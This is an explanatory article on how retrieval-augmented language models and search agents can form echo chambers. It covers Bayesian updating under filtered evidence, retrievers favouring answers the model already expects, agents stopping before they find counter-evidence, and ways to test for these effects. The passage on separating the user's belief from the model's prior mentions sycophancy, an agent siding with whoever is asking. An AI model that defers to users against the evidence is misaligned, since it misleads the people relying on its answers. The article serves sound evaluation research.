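# Echo Chambers in Retrieval-Augmented AI: What a Bayesian Model of Selective Sampling Predicts

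## Search, prior beliefs and echo chambers in AI systems

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model, which is a program trained to continue text, receives documents from a search before it answers a question. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the technique as the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Search also provides a check on what the model learned in training, because a retrieved document can contradict it.

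Suppose someone asks such a system whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The example comes from *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), which collected contested yes-or-no questions and web documents arguing each side. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to yes before searching. A search can test that initial belief. But if the belief influences which documents the system retrieves, they will tend to confirm it, and the system will become more confident without having learned much.

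This situation is commonly called an echo chamber. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021), an economics paper, uses the Cambridge English Dictionary's definition of echo chambers as "environments in which people encounter mostly beliefs or opinions that coincide ...". The dictionary adds that such environments reinforce existing views and leave alternatives mostly unconsidered. The definition used here omits that addition because it is a prediction about effects, which may turn out to be wrong. It also leaves open whether echo chambers do harm. In the Bayesian model from Gabriel Martinez and Nicholas Tenev's *Optimal Echo Chambers* (2020) (the sampling model, for short), ignoring distant reports can make an agent more accurate when it cannot tell good sources from bad.

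### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

A system's "belief" can be measured as a probability, without a theory of machine minds. Naphade gives a model the question alone and records the probability it assigns to "Yes", scaled so that "Yes" and "No" sum to one. This is the prior, the system's belief before it reads any retrieved documents. The same measurement with documents in the prompt gives the posterior. A tester who cannot see the probabilities can use the closed-book answer (the one the model gives without search) as a rougher guide to the prior. Across the four models in Naphade's main comparison, the average prior for "Yes" ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, so a prior of 60% is typical, though an average over many questions is weak evidence about the prior for caffeine in particular.

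How far should one document move that belief? Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid d)}{P(\text{no}\mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \times \frac{P(d\mid \text{yes})}{P(d\mid \text{no})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of finding a document like $d$ if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of finding it if the answer is no. A prior of 60% is odds of 60:40, or 1.5 to 1. If the system finds a study reporting better recall after coffee, and such a study is twice as likely to turn up if caffeine helps, the odds become 1.5 × 2 = 3, or a probability of 75%. If it then finds a null result with a likelihood ratio of one half, the odds return to 60:40.

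Five independent studies as good as the first would give odds of 1.5 × 32 = 48:1, or about 98%. Five news stories about a single study should leave the system not far above 75%, because the ratios multiply only when the documents are independent given the true answer.

The likelihood ratio concerns the chance of finding the document, which depends on the search as well as on the facts about caffeine. If a search would return a favourable study whichever answer is true, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the belief should stay at 60%. A system that takes the study at face value would wrongly move to 75%. Here, a filter is anything that makes documents agreeing with the prior more likely to be retrieved or read than opposing ones. Correcting for the filter means interpreting each document in light of how likely the filter was to let it through.

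### From the question to the ranked list

Tang and colleagues sort retrieval-augmented systems by who controls the sequence of steps. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the sequence in advance. In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. Both involve a question, at least one query, a ranking, some reading and an answer, and the prior can influence almost every step.

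A model's prior beliefs can affect the answer before any search begins. Some systems prompt the model to judge whether it can answer without searching, and search only if it judges that it can't. Tang and colleagues warn that models are poor at judging the limits of their own knowledge. In such a system, a model that is confidently wrong about caffeine would not retrieve any documents.

When a person writes the search query, it partly reflects their prior beliefs, and Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, measured how much. They asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, and for the search term they would use for each. An independent rater judged that a quarter of the caffeine terms leaned towards benefits or risks. The direction of the lean correlated only weakly with the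 person's belief (0.13 for caffeine, and 0.34 in another study where people picked a food or drink they were unsure about). Only 8% of people in that other study reported choosing a term to confirm what they thought.

A slanted term had a much larger effect once people typed it. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite search terms, and after a Google search on caffeine, the two groups' opinions differed by about one standard deviation. When the researchers showed everyone the same results under different search terms, they detected no difference in belief, so the search results changed people's opinions and the wording alone did not.

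When a model writes the query, its prior can enter the search more directly. One technique, HyDE, has the model write a hypothetical passage answering the question, then searches for real documents that resemble it. For the caffeine question, the model might well write that caffeine strengthens recall. HyDE averages the passage's numerical representation with the question's, so with one passage, the model's guess makes up half of the search input. A related method, Query2doc, appends the passage to several copies of the question and matches on words.

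*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with seven models on three fact-checking datasets. Retrieval improved overall, but mainly for claims where the invented passage contained something the reference evidence supported, meaning the model seemed to know the answer already. On one dataset, with GPT-4o-mini writing the passages for HyDE, the top five results recovered 40% of the reference evidence for those claims and 23.4% for the rest. Without an invented passage, they recovered 26.8% across all claims. The remaining claims may have been harder, so HyDE may not have caused the drop. Lower recall doesn't by itself mean one-sided results, but it does suggest that HyDE helps least where the model most needs correcting.

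### Why similarity is not agreement

The retriever, the component that scores and ranks documents for a query, usually works with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred to several thousand of them, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The retriever embeds the documents in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and ranks by cosine similarity:

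$$\text{sim}(Q,D) = \frac{M(Q)\cdot M(D)}{\|M(Q)\|\,\|M(D)\|}$$

Here $M$ is the embedding model, and the score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Older retrievers such as BM25 score shared words instead, and many systems combine both methods.

The formula has no term for a belief or for the side a document takes. "Caffeine improves long-term memory" and "Caffeine does not improve long-term memory" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they should score alike. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) found roughly this when it tested embedding models on retrieving arguments that support or attack a claim, with the wanted side stated in the query. On held-out data from the paper's training collection, 39.7% of the results from the strongest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, were on topic but argued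 the wrong side. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the query and document together, reduced this only to 38.5%. Further training on the task reduced it to 2%, but ordinary retrievers have not had that training.

Taken alone, this is reassuring. If a retriever can hardly distinguish between the two sides, a neutral query on a balanced collection should return some of both.

But queries often take a side, and this has some effect on what retrievers return. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) gave retrievers statements of opposing views and compared the top five Wikipedia passages for each. Every retriever's results shifted towards the view in the query. With plain questions, when the top five passages held only one side, it was more often the side that answered yes to the question as worded. These findings are compatible with those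 of Sparacino and colleagues. Topic probably has the largest effect on a passage's score, while the side taken in the query has a small effect through shared wording ("improves", "benefits"), which is enough to change the results when only five passages are chosen from millions.

So similarity search retrieves passages that agree with a prior belief when the query already reflects that belief. The retriever itself can also introduce this bias. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that eight retrievers tended to favour passages naming an answer the underlying model expected, even though the query never named it.

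However, search results may be one-sided because the collection itself holds only one side, rather than because of a filter. Chen and Choi's data allow a rough check. On a large web snapshot, their best retriever covered every listed view in its top five results for about 40% of questions, while the pooled top hundred from several other retrievers did so for 89%, so most of the missing views were in the collection. With Wikipedia, the pooled figure was only 63%, and gaps in the collection probably explain some of the missing views.

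### Opening, stopping and reading

In a fixed pipeline, the top-ranked passages usually go straight into the model's prompt, whereas a search agent also chooses which documents to read in full. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents one tool that returns up to three results, each with a title and a snippet, and another that opens a single document. A document is surfaced when it appears in the results and opened when the agent reads its full text. The distinction is not entirely sharp in practice, because even Xiao and Yu's nine-word snippets often revealed which answer a document favoured. An agent can therefore skip a document after seeing which answer it supports.

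The agent also decides when it has read enough. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an early supporting document can lead the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results, and stop before it finds any counter-evidence (documents supporting an answer other than the one it currently believes). To measure this, they distinguish the candidate pool (all the documents available for a question) from the documents the agent opened. Each document gets a score between −1 and +1 for the side it supports. If the caffeine pool held five documents at +1 and five at −1, its average would be 0. An agent that stopped after opening three documents at +1 and one at −1 would have seen an average of +0.5. Its report could cite all four accurately and pass any citation check.

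After a model reads the evidence, it still has to weigh it. It may have a strong null result in its context and answer as though the result were not there.

A system can therefore lose counter-evidence in three places, which people often lump together as "bias". The search may fail to surface the opposing documents, the agent may see them in the results but not open them, or the model may read them and discount them. Suppose the caffeine case has one supporting study with a likelihood ratio of 2 and two independent null results with a ratio of ½ each. A reader who weighs all three ends at odds of 1.5 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, or a probability of about 43%, and the answer changes to no. The system instead ends at 75% if the null results never surface, if they surface but it doesn't open them (setting aside what the snippets reveal), or if it opens them but treats each as having a ratio of 1.

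The system gives the same wrong-looking "yes" in every case, so Tang and colleagues object to scoring systems on final answers alone. Such scores don't distinguish evidence the system never retrieved from evidence it retrieved and ignored. This matters in practice because Xiao and Yu's experiments found that different models fail at different points. Better search will do little for a system that already opens the null results and disregards them.

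Discounting a document is sometimes correct, since a badly run study deserves a ratio near 1. Calling the third case a loss therefore requires judging how much weight the document deserved, which is harder than checking a log to see whether the agent opened it.

### The system's prior and the user's belief

The discussion so far has covered only the model's prior beliefs. Users have prior beliefs too, and these can conflict with the model's. For example, a user might write that they think caffeine doesn't help memory and ask the system to check, while the model's prior probability that it does is 60%.

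Xiao and Yu's set-up shows how to separate these. Their questions concern invented people and events, so the model has almost no relevant knowledge. In one condition, the user names a wrong candidate, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. If the agent then favours that candidate, the user's remark must be the source. Xiao and Yu point out that this could still reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. In another condition, the agent states its own first guess before searching. This is closer to a prior, though the agent has little basis for a guess about fictional people.

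Some deference to the user is reasonable, because a user's opinion can count as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, just as a document can. But if the opinion also shapes the query and the results agree with it, the system may count one opinion twice. Anyone testing a system should therefore estimate its prior from a neutrally worded question without search, then run the search both with and without the user's opinion.

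Filtering sources by agreement can be reasonable, so judging a particular system starts with deciding whether such filtering is justified there. Measurements can then show whether the ranking favours documents that match the language model's existing answers, whether the agent looks for and opens opposing documents, and how the model weighs them after reading them. The next questions are whether real sources fit the sampling model's assumptions and whether the range of evidence narrows further with repeated use. The choice of remedy comes last because it depends on the stage at which counter-evidence was lost.

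## Deciding when filtering by agreement is justified

The sampling model describes an agent estimating a number, such as how many points caffeine adds to a recall score. The agent starts with a prior and chooses a sampling radius, the greatest distance from the prior's mean at which it will accept a report. It then reads one report. Some sources are more accurate (high-type) and others less accurate (low-type), and the agent can't tell which kind it has drawn. A report far from the prior is more likely to come from a low-type source, so distance gives the agent a rough way to screen for quality. *Optimal Echo Chambers* proves that if low-type sources are inaccurate enough, a finite radius gives more accurate beliefs on average than accepting reports at any distance. Whether this supports filtering in a retrieval system depends on how well the system matches the model.

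### Matching the model to a retrieval system

The prior corresponds to what the language model would answer without search. A report is the figure a document gives, and the source type is how reliable the figure's source is, which might be a large trial or a supplement seller's blog.

The radius is harder to identify in a retrieval system because nobody sets one. The wording of the query, the limit to the top few results, and the agent's choice of what to open all make documents far from the prior less likely to reach the reader, but don't rule them out. This difference from the model's sharp cut-off is probably minor. An appendix to *Optimal Echo Chambers* replaces the cut-off with a weighting that falls gradually with distance from the prior mean, and filtering can still beat unfiltered sampling when source quality varies enough.

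A more important difference is that the agent in the model chooses its radius to make its beliefs as accurate as possible, whereas a retriever's filter is usually a by-product of training, so there is no reason to expect it to be the right size. The best radius can be surprisingly wide. In the paper's worked example, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, half the sources are high-type with an error variance of 0.5, and the rest are low-type with an error variance of 3. The best radius is about 2.35. Under the normal distribution, that radius admits about 94% of high-type reports and 76% of low-type ones, so the best filter excludes only about 15% of all reports. A system that drops four out of five opposing documents filters much more harshly.

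The model also fits yes-or-no questions badly. With only two possible answers, a document can only agree or disagree, so there are no moderately distant reports to learn from. *Optimal Echo Chambers* points out that agreement there may raise the agent's trust in a source but won't change what the agent does. The case for filtering is therefore much weaker when the question is whether caffeine improves memory than when it is how much caffeine improves memory.

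### Estimating the prior

Checking whether a system favours documents that agree with its prior requires an estimate of that prior. *BASIL* (2025), which studies sycophancy, defines a language model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked for them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as the prior the model's distribution over answers before it receives any external information. The two methods can give different numbers for the same model.

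If the developer exposes the probabilities of the answer words, which Naphade used, they are the easiest estimate of belief to obtain. However, they also reflect biases toward particular labels and positions. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 59 model versions choices in which any option was acceptable, and found uneven choices in 743 of 1,053 tests. Models chose the first option more often than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons. Average scores can hide the problem. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on a set of reasoning questions both before and after relabelling, but five answers had changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. A tester should therefore ask each question with the options in both orders and under different labels, then average the results. If the system reasons at length before it answers, answer-word probabilities also miss any change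 in belief during that reasoning.

Asking the same closed-book question repeatedly gives an estimate of the model's probability for an answer, and it works on any system. If 30 of 50 runs answer yes, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But the frequency of an answer may not equal the model's probability for it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B to simulate coins with stated biases. The model was good at recognising which coin had produced a set of flips, yet its simulated flips leaned towards ones. This test didn't involve factual questions, so it points to a possible error in the method but doesn't measure it. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also changes the frequencies without changing the information stored in the model.

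For numerical questions, the tester can take the mean and spread of the repeated answers. The spread is the less trustworthy of the two. A model that gives the same figure fifty times has a spread of zero, which can't be its real uncertainty, and habits can produce false clusters: when Satla and Nagaraj had 43 model versions pick random whole numbers between 1 and 10, the commonest pick for 38 of them was 7. Errors in the spread matter because it sets how far a report should move the estimate. With normal distributions and no filter, the weight on a report is

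$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $\sigma_q^2$ the variance of the source's error. For a source with an error variance of 0.5, a prior variance of 1 gives a weight of two-thirds. If the tester underestimates the prior's standard deviation by half, the variance falls to 0.25 and the weight to one-third, and a system that updates correctly will look too easily swayed. Asking the model for a range that it is 90% sure contains the answer gives a second estimate of the spread.

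A model's 50% estimate can reflect good evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) separates these cases by sampling repeatedly and offering a "cannot comment" option, so that frequent abstentions produce a more diffuse estimate. This matters because filtering by agreement uses the prior as a test of quality, and it is a poor test when the prior isn't based on evidence.

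An agent's stated belief may also differ from the one it acts on. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) measured both, using a second model to extract beliefs from the agent's written reasoning and computing another set from the experiments it proposed. The equivalent for a search agent would be comparing its closed-book answer with the answer its first queries presuppose. When two methods give different results for which answer the model favours, it's better to treat the prior as unknown and leave the question out of any test of filtering.

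### Scarce reading, hidden quality and correction

The argument for filtering in the sampling model needs scarce reading capacity, hidden source quality and a reader who corrects for the filter.

The agent in the model reads a single report. If that report is bad, nothing else will reveal it, so screening by distance from the prior is worth the loss of some useful surprises. A system that reads dozens of documents has less need of this, because it can compare the documents with one another. In the worked example, the average error variance across both source types is 1.75. The mean of twenty independent reports would have an error variance of about 0.09, compared with 1 for the prior. A reader who can't tell good sources from bad, and who filters nothing, would still end up with an accurate estimate. (Twenty reports that share an error would help much less.)

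Systems still have limits on how much they can read. Every document takes up context, money and time, and a system that must answer within seconds may pass only five passages to the model out of hundreds on the topic. Researchers impose limits too. Xiao and Yu, for example, allowed their agents between 3 and 12 tool calls. These limits are a fair reason to filter in fast, cheap systems, but a less convincing one in research agents, which often stop early by choice. When Xiao and colleagues allowed agents up to ten rounds of reading and let them decide when to stop, the agents averaged about five rounds. Scarcity doesn't justify skipping the opposing documents when an agent leaves half its allowance unused. So a system that reads dozens of documents meets this condition only weakly, and it is more useful to ask whether it could have read more without using too much context, money or time.

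The quality of a source can also be partly visible. If a system can tell that one page reports a randomised trial and another sells caffeine tablets, it can filter by quality directly and doesn't need agreement as a proxy. *Optimal Echo Chambers* similarly concludes that marking high-quality sources would remove people's need to filter by content. Agreement is useful only for differences in quality that visible signs don't reveal, and only if the prior doesn't share the sources' mistakes.

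In the sampling model, correction comes for free. The agent knows its radius and updates on the distribution of reports inside it. If $f(s\mid\omega)$ is the probability density of report $s$ when the true value is $\omega$, and $F$ is the cumulative version, the density inside a radius $r$ around the prior mean $\omega_0$ is

$$\frac{f(s\mid\omega)}{F(\omega_0+r\mid\omega)-F(\omega_0-r\mid\omega)}$$

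The denominator is the chance that a report would pass the filter if the true value were $\omega$. In a retrieval system, one component filters the documents and another reads them. The prompt contains five documents and normally no record of what the search left out, so the language model lacks the denominator it would need to divide by. It could take the documents at face value, and *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that this need not be careless. A Bayesian would also average the visible evidence if their model of the world wrongly left out how advocates chose what to show. A mild filter might still help such a reader, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

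### What a filtered document is worth

An example with two possible answers, A and B, shows how much correcting for the filter matters. Suppose each document independently favours the true answer with probability $p = 2/3$. The system leans towards A, and its filter keeps every document for A but only one in five for B. It searches until it has read a fixed number of documents. Ignoring the filter, each document for A has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of A.

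If A is true, two-thirds of the collection favours A. The other third favours B, and a fifth of that, or 1/15 of the collection, gets through. A documents therefore make up (2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 1/15) = 10/11 of what the system reads. If B is true, the same steps give (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/15) = 5/7. The likelihood ratios follow:

$$\text{A document: } \frac{10/11}{5/7}=\frac{14}{11}\approx 1.27 \text{ for A}\qquad \text{B document: } \frac{2/7}{1/11}=\frac{22}{7}\approx 3.1 \text{ for B}$$

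A document that supports A is weak evidence because the system would probably have read one whichever answer was true. A document that supports B is stronger evidence than the 2 to 1 it would be without filtering, because when B is true there are more B documents and fewer A documents to displace them.

In both cases, the correction is to multiply a document's face-value ratio for A by 7/11, because the filter lets through 11/15 of the collection if A is true and 7/15 if B is true. This is the two-answer version of dividing by the denominator in the sampling model, and it also pushes belief away from the prior. With normal distributions, *Optimal Echo Chambers* shows that a correcting agent changes its belief more in response to a given report when the agent's radius is smaller.

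Starting from odds of 60:40, five A documents justify odds of 1.5 × 1.27⁵ ≈ 5, or a probability of about 83%. A reader who ignores the filter computes 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, or 98%. The gap depends on the share of B documents the filter keeps:

| Share of B documents kept | Ratio of an A document, for A | Ratio of a B document, for B | Justified belief in A after five A documents | Belief if the reader ignores the filter |
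|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 | 98% | 98% |
| One in two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 94% | 98% |
| One in five | 1.27 | 3.1 | 83% | 98% |
| None | 1 | none arrive | 60% | 98% |

In the last row, A documents carry no information, because the system would read nothing else whichever answer was true.

Ignoring the filter does more harm when the prior is wrong. Suppose B is true. A documents then reach the reader in proportion to $1-p$, and B documents in proportion to $pk$, where $k$ is the share of B documents kept. A reader who takes them at face value doubles the odds on A for each A document and halves them for each B document, and so drifts towards A whenever

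$$k<\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 2/3$ the threshold is one half, and a filter that keeps one in five is well below it. A typical run of 21 documents would contain 15 for A and 6 for B. A reader who ignores the filter reaches odds of 1.5 × 2⁹ = 768 to 1 on A, or 99.9% confidence in the wrong answer. A reader who corrects for it multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by 14/11 for each A document and 7/22 for each B document, which gives A a probability of about 5%. Reading more widens the gap, because the correcting reader continues to learn the truth as long as some B documents get through.

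The threshold rises with the accuracy of the documents. If they are right 90% of the time, a filter has to block almost nine in ten opposing documents before it misleads a face-value reader in this way. If they are right 60% of the time, blocking just over a third is enough. This complicates any defence of a system that cites the sampling model, because the unreliable sources that make filtering worthwhile for a reader who corrects for it also make it dangerous for a reader who doesn't.

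In the two-answer example, nobody gains from the filter, because all the documents are equally reliable and there are no bad ones to screen out. On average, a filtered document moves the correcting reader's log odds towards the truth half as much as an unfiltered one if A is true, and two-thirds as much if B is true. To justify filtering, the benefit of screening has to exceed that loss.

### People who misjudge selective sharing

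*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) models readers who correct for a filter, but not enough. In this economic model, people want to know which of two states, A or B, is true. In each period a person may receive a piece of news, which is right with probability $q$, and may pass it on. Normal friends pass on everything, while dogmatic friends pass on only news that supports their side.

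Here the listener can notice silence, so a shared item keeps its full likelihood ratio, and the listener corrects for filtering by treating a dogmatic friend's silence as a sign that the friend may have suppressed something. The same logic would apply to a retrieval system that logged what it held back. With five A documents read and two documents blocked by a filter that blocks only B, the odds on A would be 1.5 × 2⁵ ÷ 2² = 12, a probability of 92%. Without such a log, the reader has to work from overall pass rates, as in the table.

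People who understand how their friends select news learn the truth in the long run, however unbalanced their circle of friends. Bowen and colleagues assume instead that people underestimate how often their friends receive news, and so too often take silence to mean that a friend has none. If a person also has more dogmatic friends on one side than the other, and $q$ is below a threshold, that person ends up certain of the larger dogmatic group's answer, whether or not it's true. The threshold rises with the imbalance and with the size of the misjudgement, and falls as the number of normal friends increases. A slight misjudgement can be enough, but only if the news is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

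If the listener ignores silence, the condition reduces to the threshold derived above. Suppose a listener has ten friends who share only A news, one normal friend and their own first-hand news. They can receive A news through twelve channels and B news through two, so $k$ is 1/6. If B is true, the listener drifts towards A unless the news is right more than six times in seven.

Over a short run of news, having equal numbers of dogmatic friends on each side does not prevent a shift in belief. After one round, the average belief moves towards the answer the person already favoured, because friends on that side are more likely to have something to share. When the prior and the imbalance favour the same answer, the shift occurs at every level of quality below certainty. This case applies to retrieval, since a filter that follows the prior is always unbalanced in the prior's direction.

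The assumption that people misjudge selection has experimental support. Bowen and colleagues review a 2020 experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which subjects knew exactly how their information had been selected. Many ignored the selection, others allowed for part of it, and reminders reduced the error without removing it. The experiment tested people, and a language model could be better or worse at allowing for selection.

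### Whether language models correct for selection

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether a language model corrects for how a search selected the documents it reads, though several come close.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, told models exactly how a set of reports was produced and compared their answers with the exact posterior. The experiment tested shared sources rather than selection. Two sources issued three reports each, every report was right 65% of the time, and the errors of reports from the same source ranged from independent to identical. When the errors were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once made their answers worse by almost exactly the error built into that instruction, so their answers without it must have been close to perfect. Strong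 models can therefore do this kind of arithmetic when the prompt includes the numbers. But a search's pass rates are rarely given, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would allow for a filter that the prompt didn't mention.

Other work suggests it might not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined models that check clinical notes for errors. Only 6.1% of candidate omissions survived verification, compared with 32.2% of candidate wrong doses. The paper's explanation is that a missing item leaves no text for the judge to point to. It also cites earlier work in which inserting a placeholder at each gap recovered much of the loss. Documents dropped by a search also leave no text to point to, although noticing a missing allergy in a note is a different task from discounting the evidence that remains.

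*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem that isolates reasoning about selection. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a random other door with a sheep behind it, and it's the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, but had only a 50% chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car. Staying therefore wins two times in three, the reverse of the usual advice to switch. A model that solves the puzzle can reason about a selection rule stated in the question, but in retrieval it also has to infer the rule.

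A model that underreacts to all evidence could appear to be correcting for the filter. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models follow Bayes' rule more consistently, but that every model it tested updated less than the rule required. Such a model might treat an A document as worth 1.27 when its face value is 2, and so seem to be allowing for the filter. The B documents would distinguish the two cases, because a model that underreacts discounts those too, whereas a correcting model should give them more than their face value.

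A direct test could use this asymmetry by showing a model the same documents twice, described once as a random sample and once as the output of a search that drops four in five documents opposing A. In the two-answer example, the second description should lower the model's belief in A from 98% to 83% when it has seen five A documents, and from 43% to about 32% when it has seen a single B document. A third run, with the filter applied but not described, would show what the model does in ordinary use.

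Both the test and any correction depend on knowing the filter's pass rate. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) estimates a similar rate for agents that choose which statistical analysis to report, by rerunning the agent with the same prompt on new versions of the data and counting how often it makes the same choice. This requires no access to the agent's reasoning. For search, the tester could swap which documents support A and which support B, rerun the agent, and count how many documents it reads on each side.

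Xiao and colleagues apply a correction outside the language model. They predict which side each available document supports, then adjust that prediction using the documents the agent read, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to select. For a public research agent, simply averaging the documents read estimated the average direction of the available evidence with an error of 0.573. The predictions alone reduced the error to 0.240, and the adjustment brought it to 0.229, a total reduction of 60%. If the agent could never reach some documents, the method gives a range. For example, if 30% are out of reach and the rest average +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, the true average could be anywhere from +0.05 to +0.65.

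Until someone runs the direct test, it is safer to assume that the language model does not correct for the filtering of its documents. Anyone defending filtering by agreement would then need to show that opposing documents get through at a rate above $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is a cautious estimate of how often the documents are right.

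## Testing whether the ranking favours answers the model already holds

A retriever can rank documents by how well they match an expected answer that the query never mentions, because most embedding models start out as language models. A developer takes a model trained to predict words (the backbone) and trains it further so that a question and a passage answering it get similar embeddings. The passage usually contains the answer, so if the backbone can already produce that answer, training can easily improve the match by moving the question's embedding towards the answer's.

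In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) found signs that DPR, an early retriever built on the language model BERT, favours answers the model already holds. They passed each question's embedding through BERT's original word-prediction layer, which retrieval training leaves unchanged, and listed the highest-scoring words. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the list included "nine". Across many questions, about 14% of the top five words were absent from the question but present in the passage that answered it, though these included related terms as well as answers.

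Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) used the same method in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* and got readable word lists from eight embedding models built on larger language models. Their examples contain related words, such as "birds" for a question about parrot diseases, rather than answers. So we can't tell from a word list whether a newer retriever leans towards an answer, or whether that lean changes the ranking.

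A stronger claim, that a retriever can find only what its backbone already knows, has held up less well. Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, drew roughly this conclusion about DPR. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, repeated part of the analysis and found the same pattern for DPR but not for Contriever or a retriever built on Llama. The ranking can be biased even if the stronger claim is false, because the backbone's knowledge only has to shift some scores.

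### The paired-passage test

Avigad and colleagues tested directly whether the ranking favours answers the model already holds, an effect they called search-by-answer bias. They used a public collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. One fact is that Mukul Roy is a citizen of India. They drew an alternative answer, Bulgaria, from the other countries in the collection's citizenship facts. They then scored "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against a question about Roy's country of citizenship. Both sentences match the question equally well in subject and relation, so a retriever that looked only for those would not favour either.

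To measure which answer the model expected, they gave it the unfinished sentence $u$, "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and computed

$$x=\log P(\text{India}\mid u)-\log P(\text{Bulgaria}\mid u)$$

The probabilities come from the trained retriever's network combined with the backbone's word-prediction layer, without any passages. When $x$ is 0, the model gives India and Bulgaria equal probability, and when $x$ is 2.3, it makes India ten times as probable as Bulgaria. A retriever that searches by answer should give the India sentence a larger advantage as $x$ rises.

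In a harder version, the expected answer appears in a sentence about something else, so "Mukul Roy died in India" competes with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". A retriever that ranked sentences by their relevance to the question would always choose the citizenship sentence. The researchers ran both versions on eight retrievers, with 1,000 facts for each.

| Retriever | Correlation, only the answer differs | Preferred the expected answer | Correlation, expected answer in the wrong statement | Preferred the wrong statement |
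|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

The correlations between $x$ and the difference in retrieval scores are all positive but modest. When only the answer differs, $x$ accounts for about 4% of the variation in DPR's score differences and 27% in Qwen3-Embedding-4B's. More strikingly, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the wrong statement higher in 65% of the harder pairs, and in 75% among the 500 facts where $x$ was highest. The correlations stayed positive when the researchers measured $x$ on the backbone before any retrieval training, so retrieval training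 probably didn't create the preference.

A further test used questions with several correct answers and passages from a real collection. For each question, it compared a familiar answer, one among the model's top five predictions, with correct answers the model ranked below twentieth. With all eight retrievers, passages supporting the familiar answer tended to rank higher within the top hundred results. This test is closer to what a user would experience, but it is weaker evidence of bias, because a familiar answer probably has more passages written about it and would do well even in a neutral ranking. The paired test avoids this problem by giving each answer exactly one passage.

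The paired test is also limited because its passages are single sentences made from templates, and the wording of the templates strongly affects the results. In the harder version, Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong statement every time for one type of fact ("instance of") and never for another (diplomatic relations), so the overall rates depend on the mix of facts. The correlations are more robust, since they were positive in 75 of the 91 combinations of retriever and type of fact that had at least 30 examples, and in 84 of 91 when only the answer differed.

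The test also covers only answers that the model treats as a single token (a word or part of one). It doesn't cover questions like whether caffeine improves memory, where passages on both sides use nearly the same words.

The most important limit for judging echo chambers is that the researchers kept only facts where the model favoured the recorded answer over the alternative. This excluded between 16% and 41% of the candidates, depending on the retriever, and those were the facts where the model's expectation was wrong. Without them, it's hard to tell whether a retriever follows the model's expectation or has learned in some other way that Mukul Roy and India go together.

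### Running the test on another retriever

The design only requires scoring a passage against a query, so it works on most retrievers. To judge a whole system, a tester should measure $x$ on the language model that writes the answers. The retriever's backbone is usually a different model, and its expectations form a filter in the sense used here only if they agree with the answering model's prior. The two will often agree on well-known facts, since both models learned from similar text, but this needs checking.

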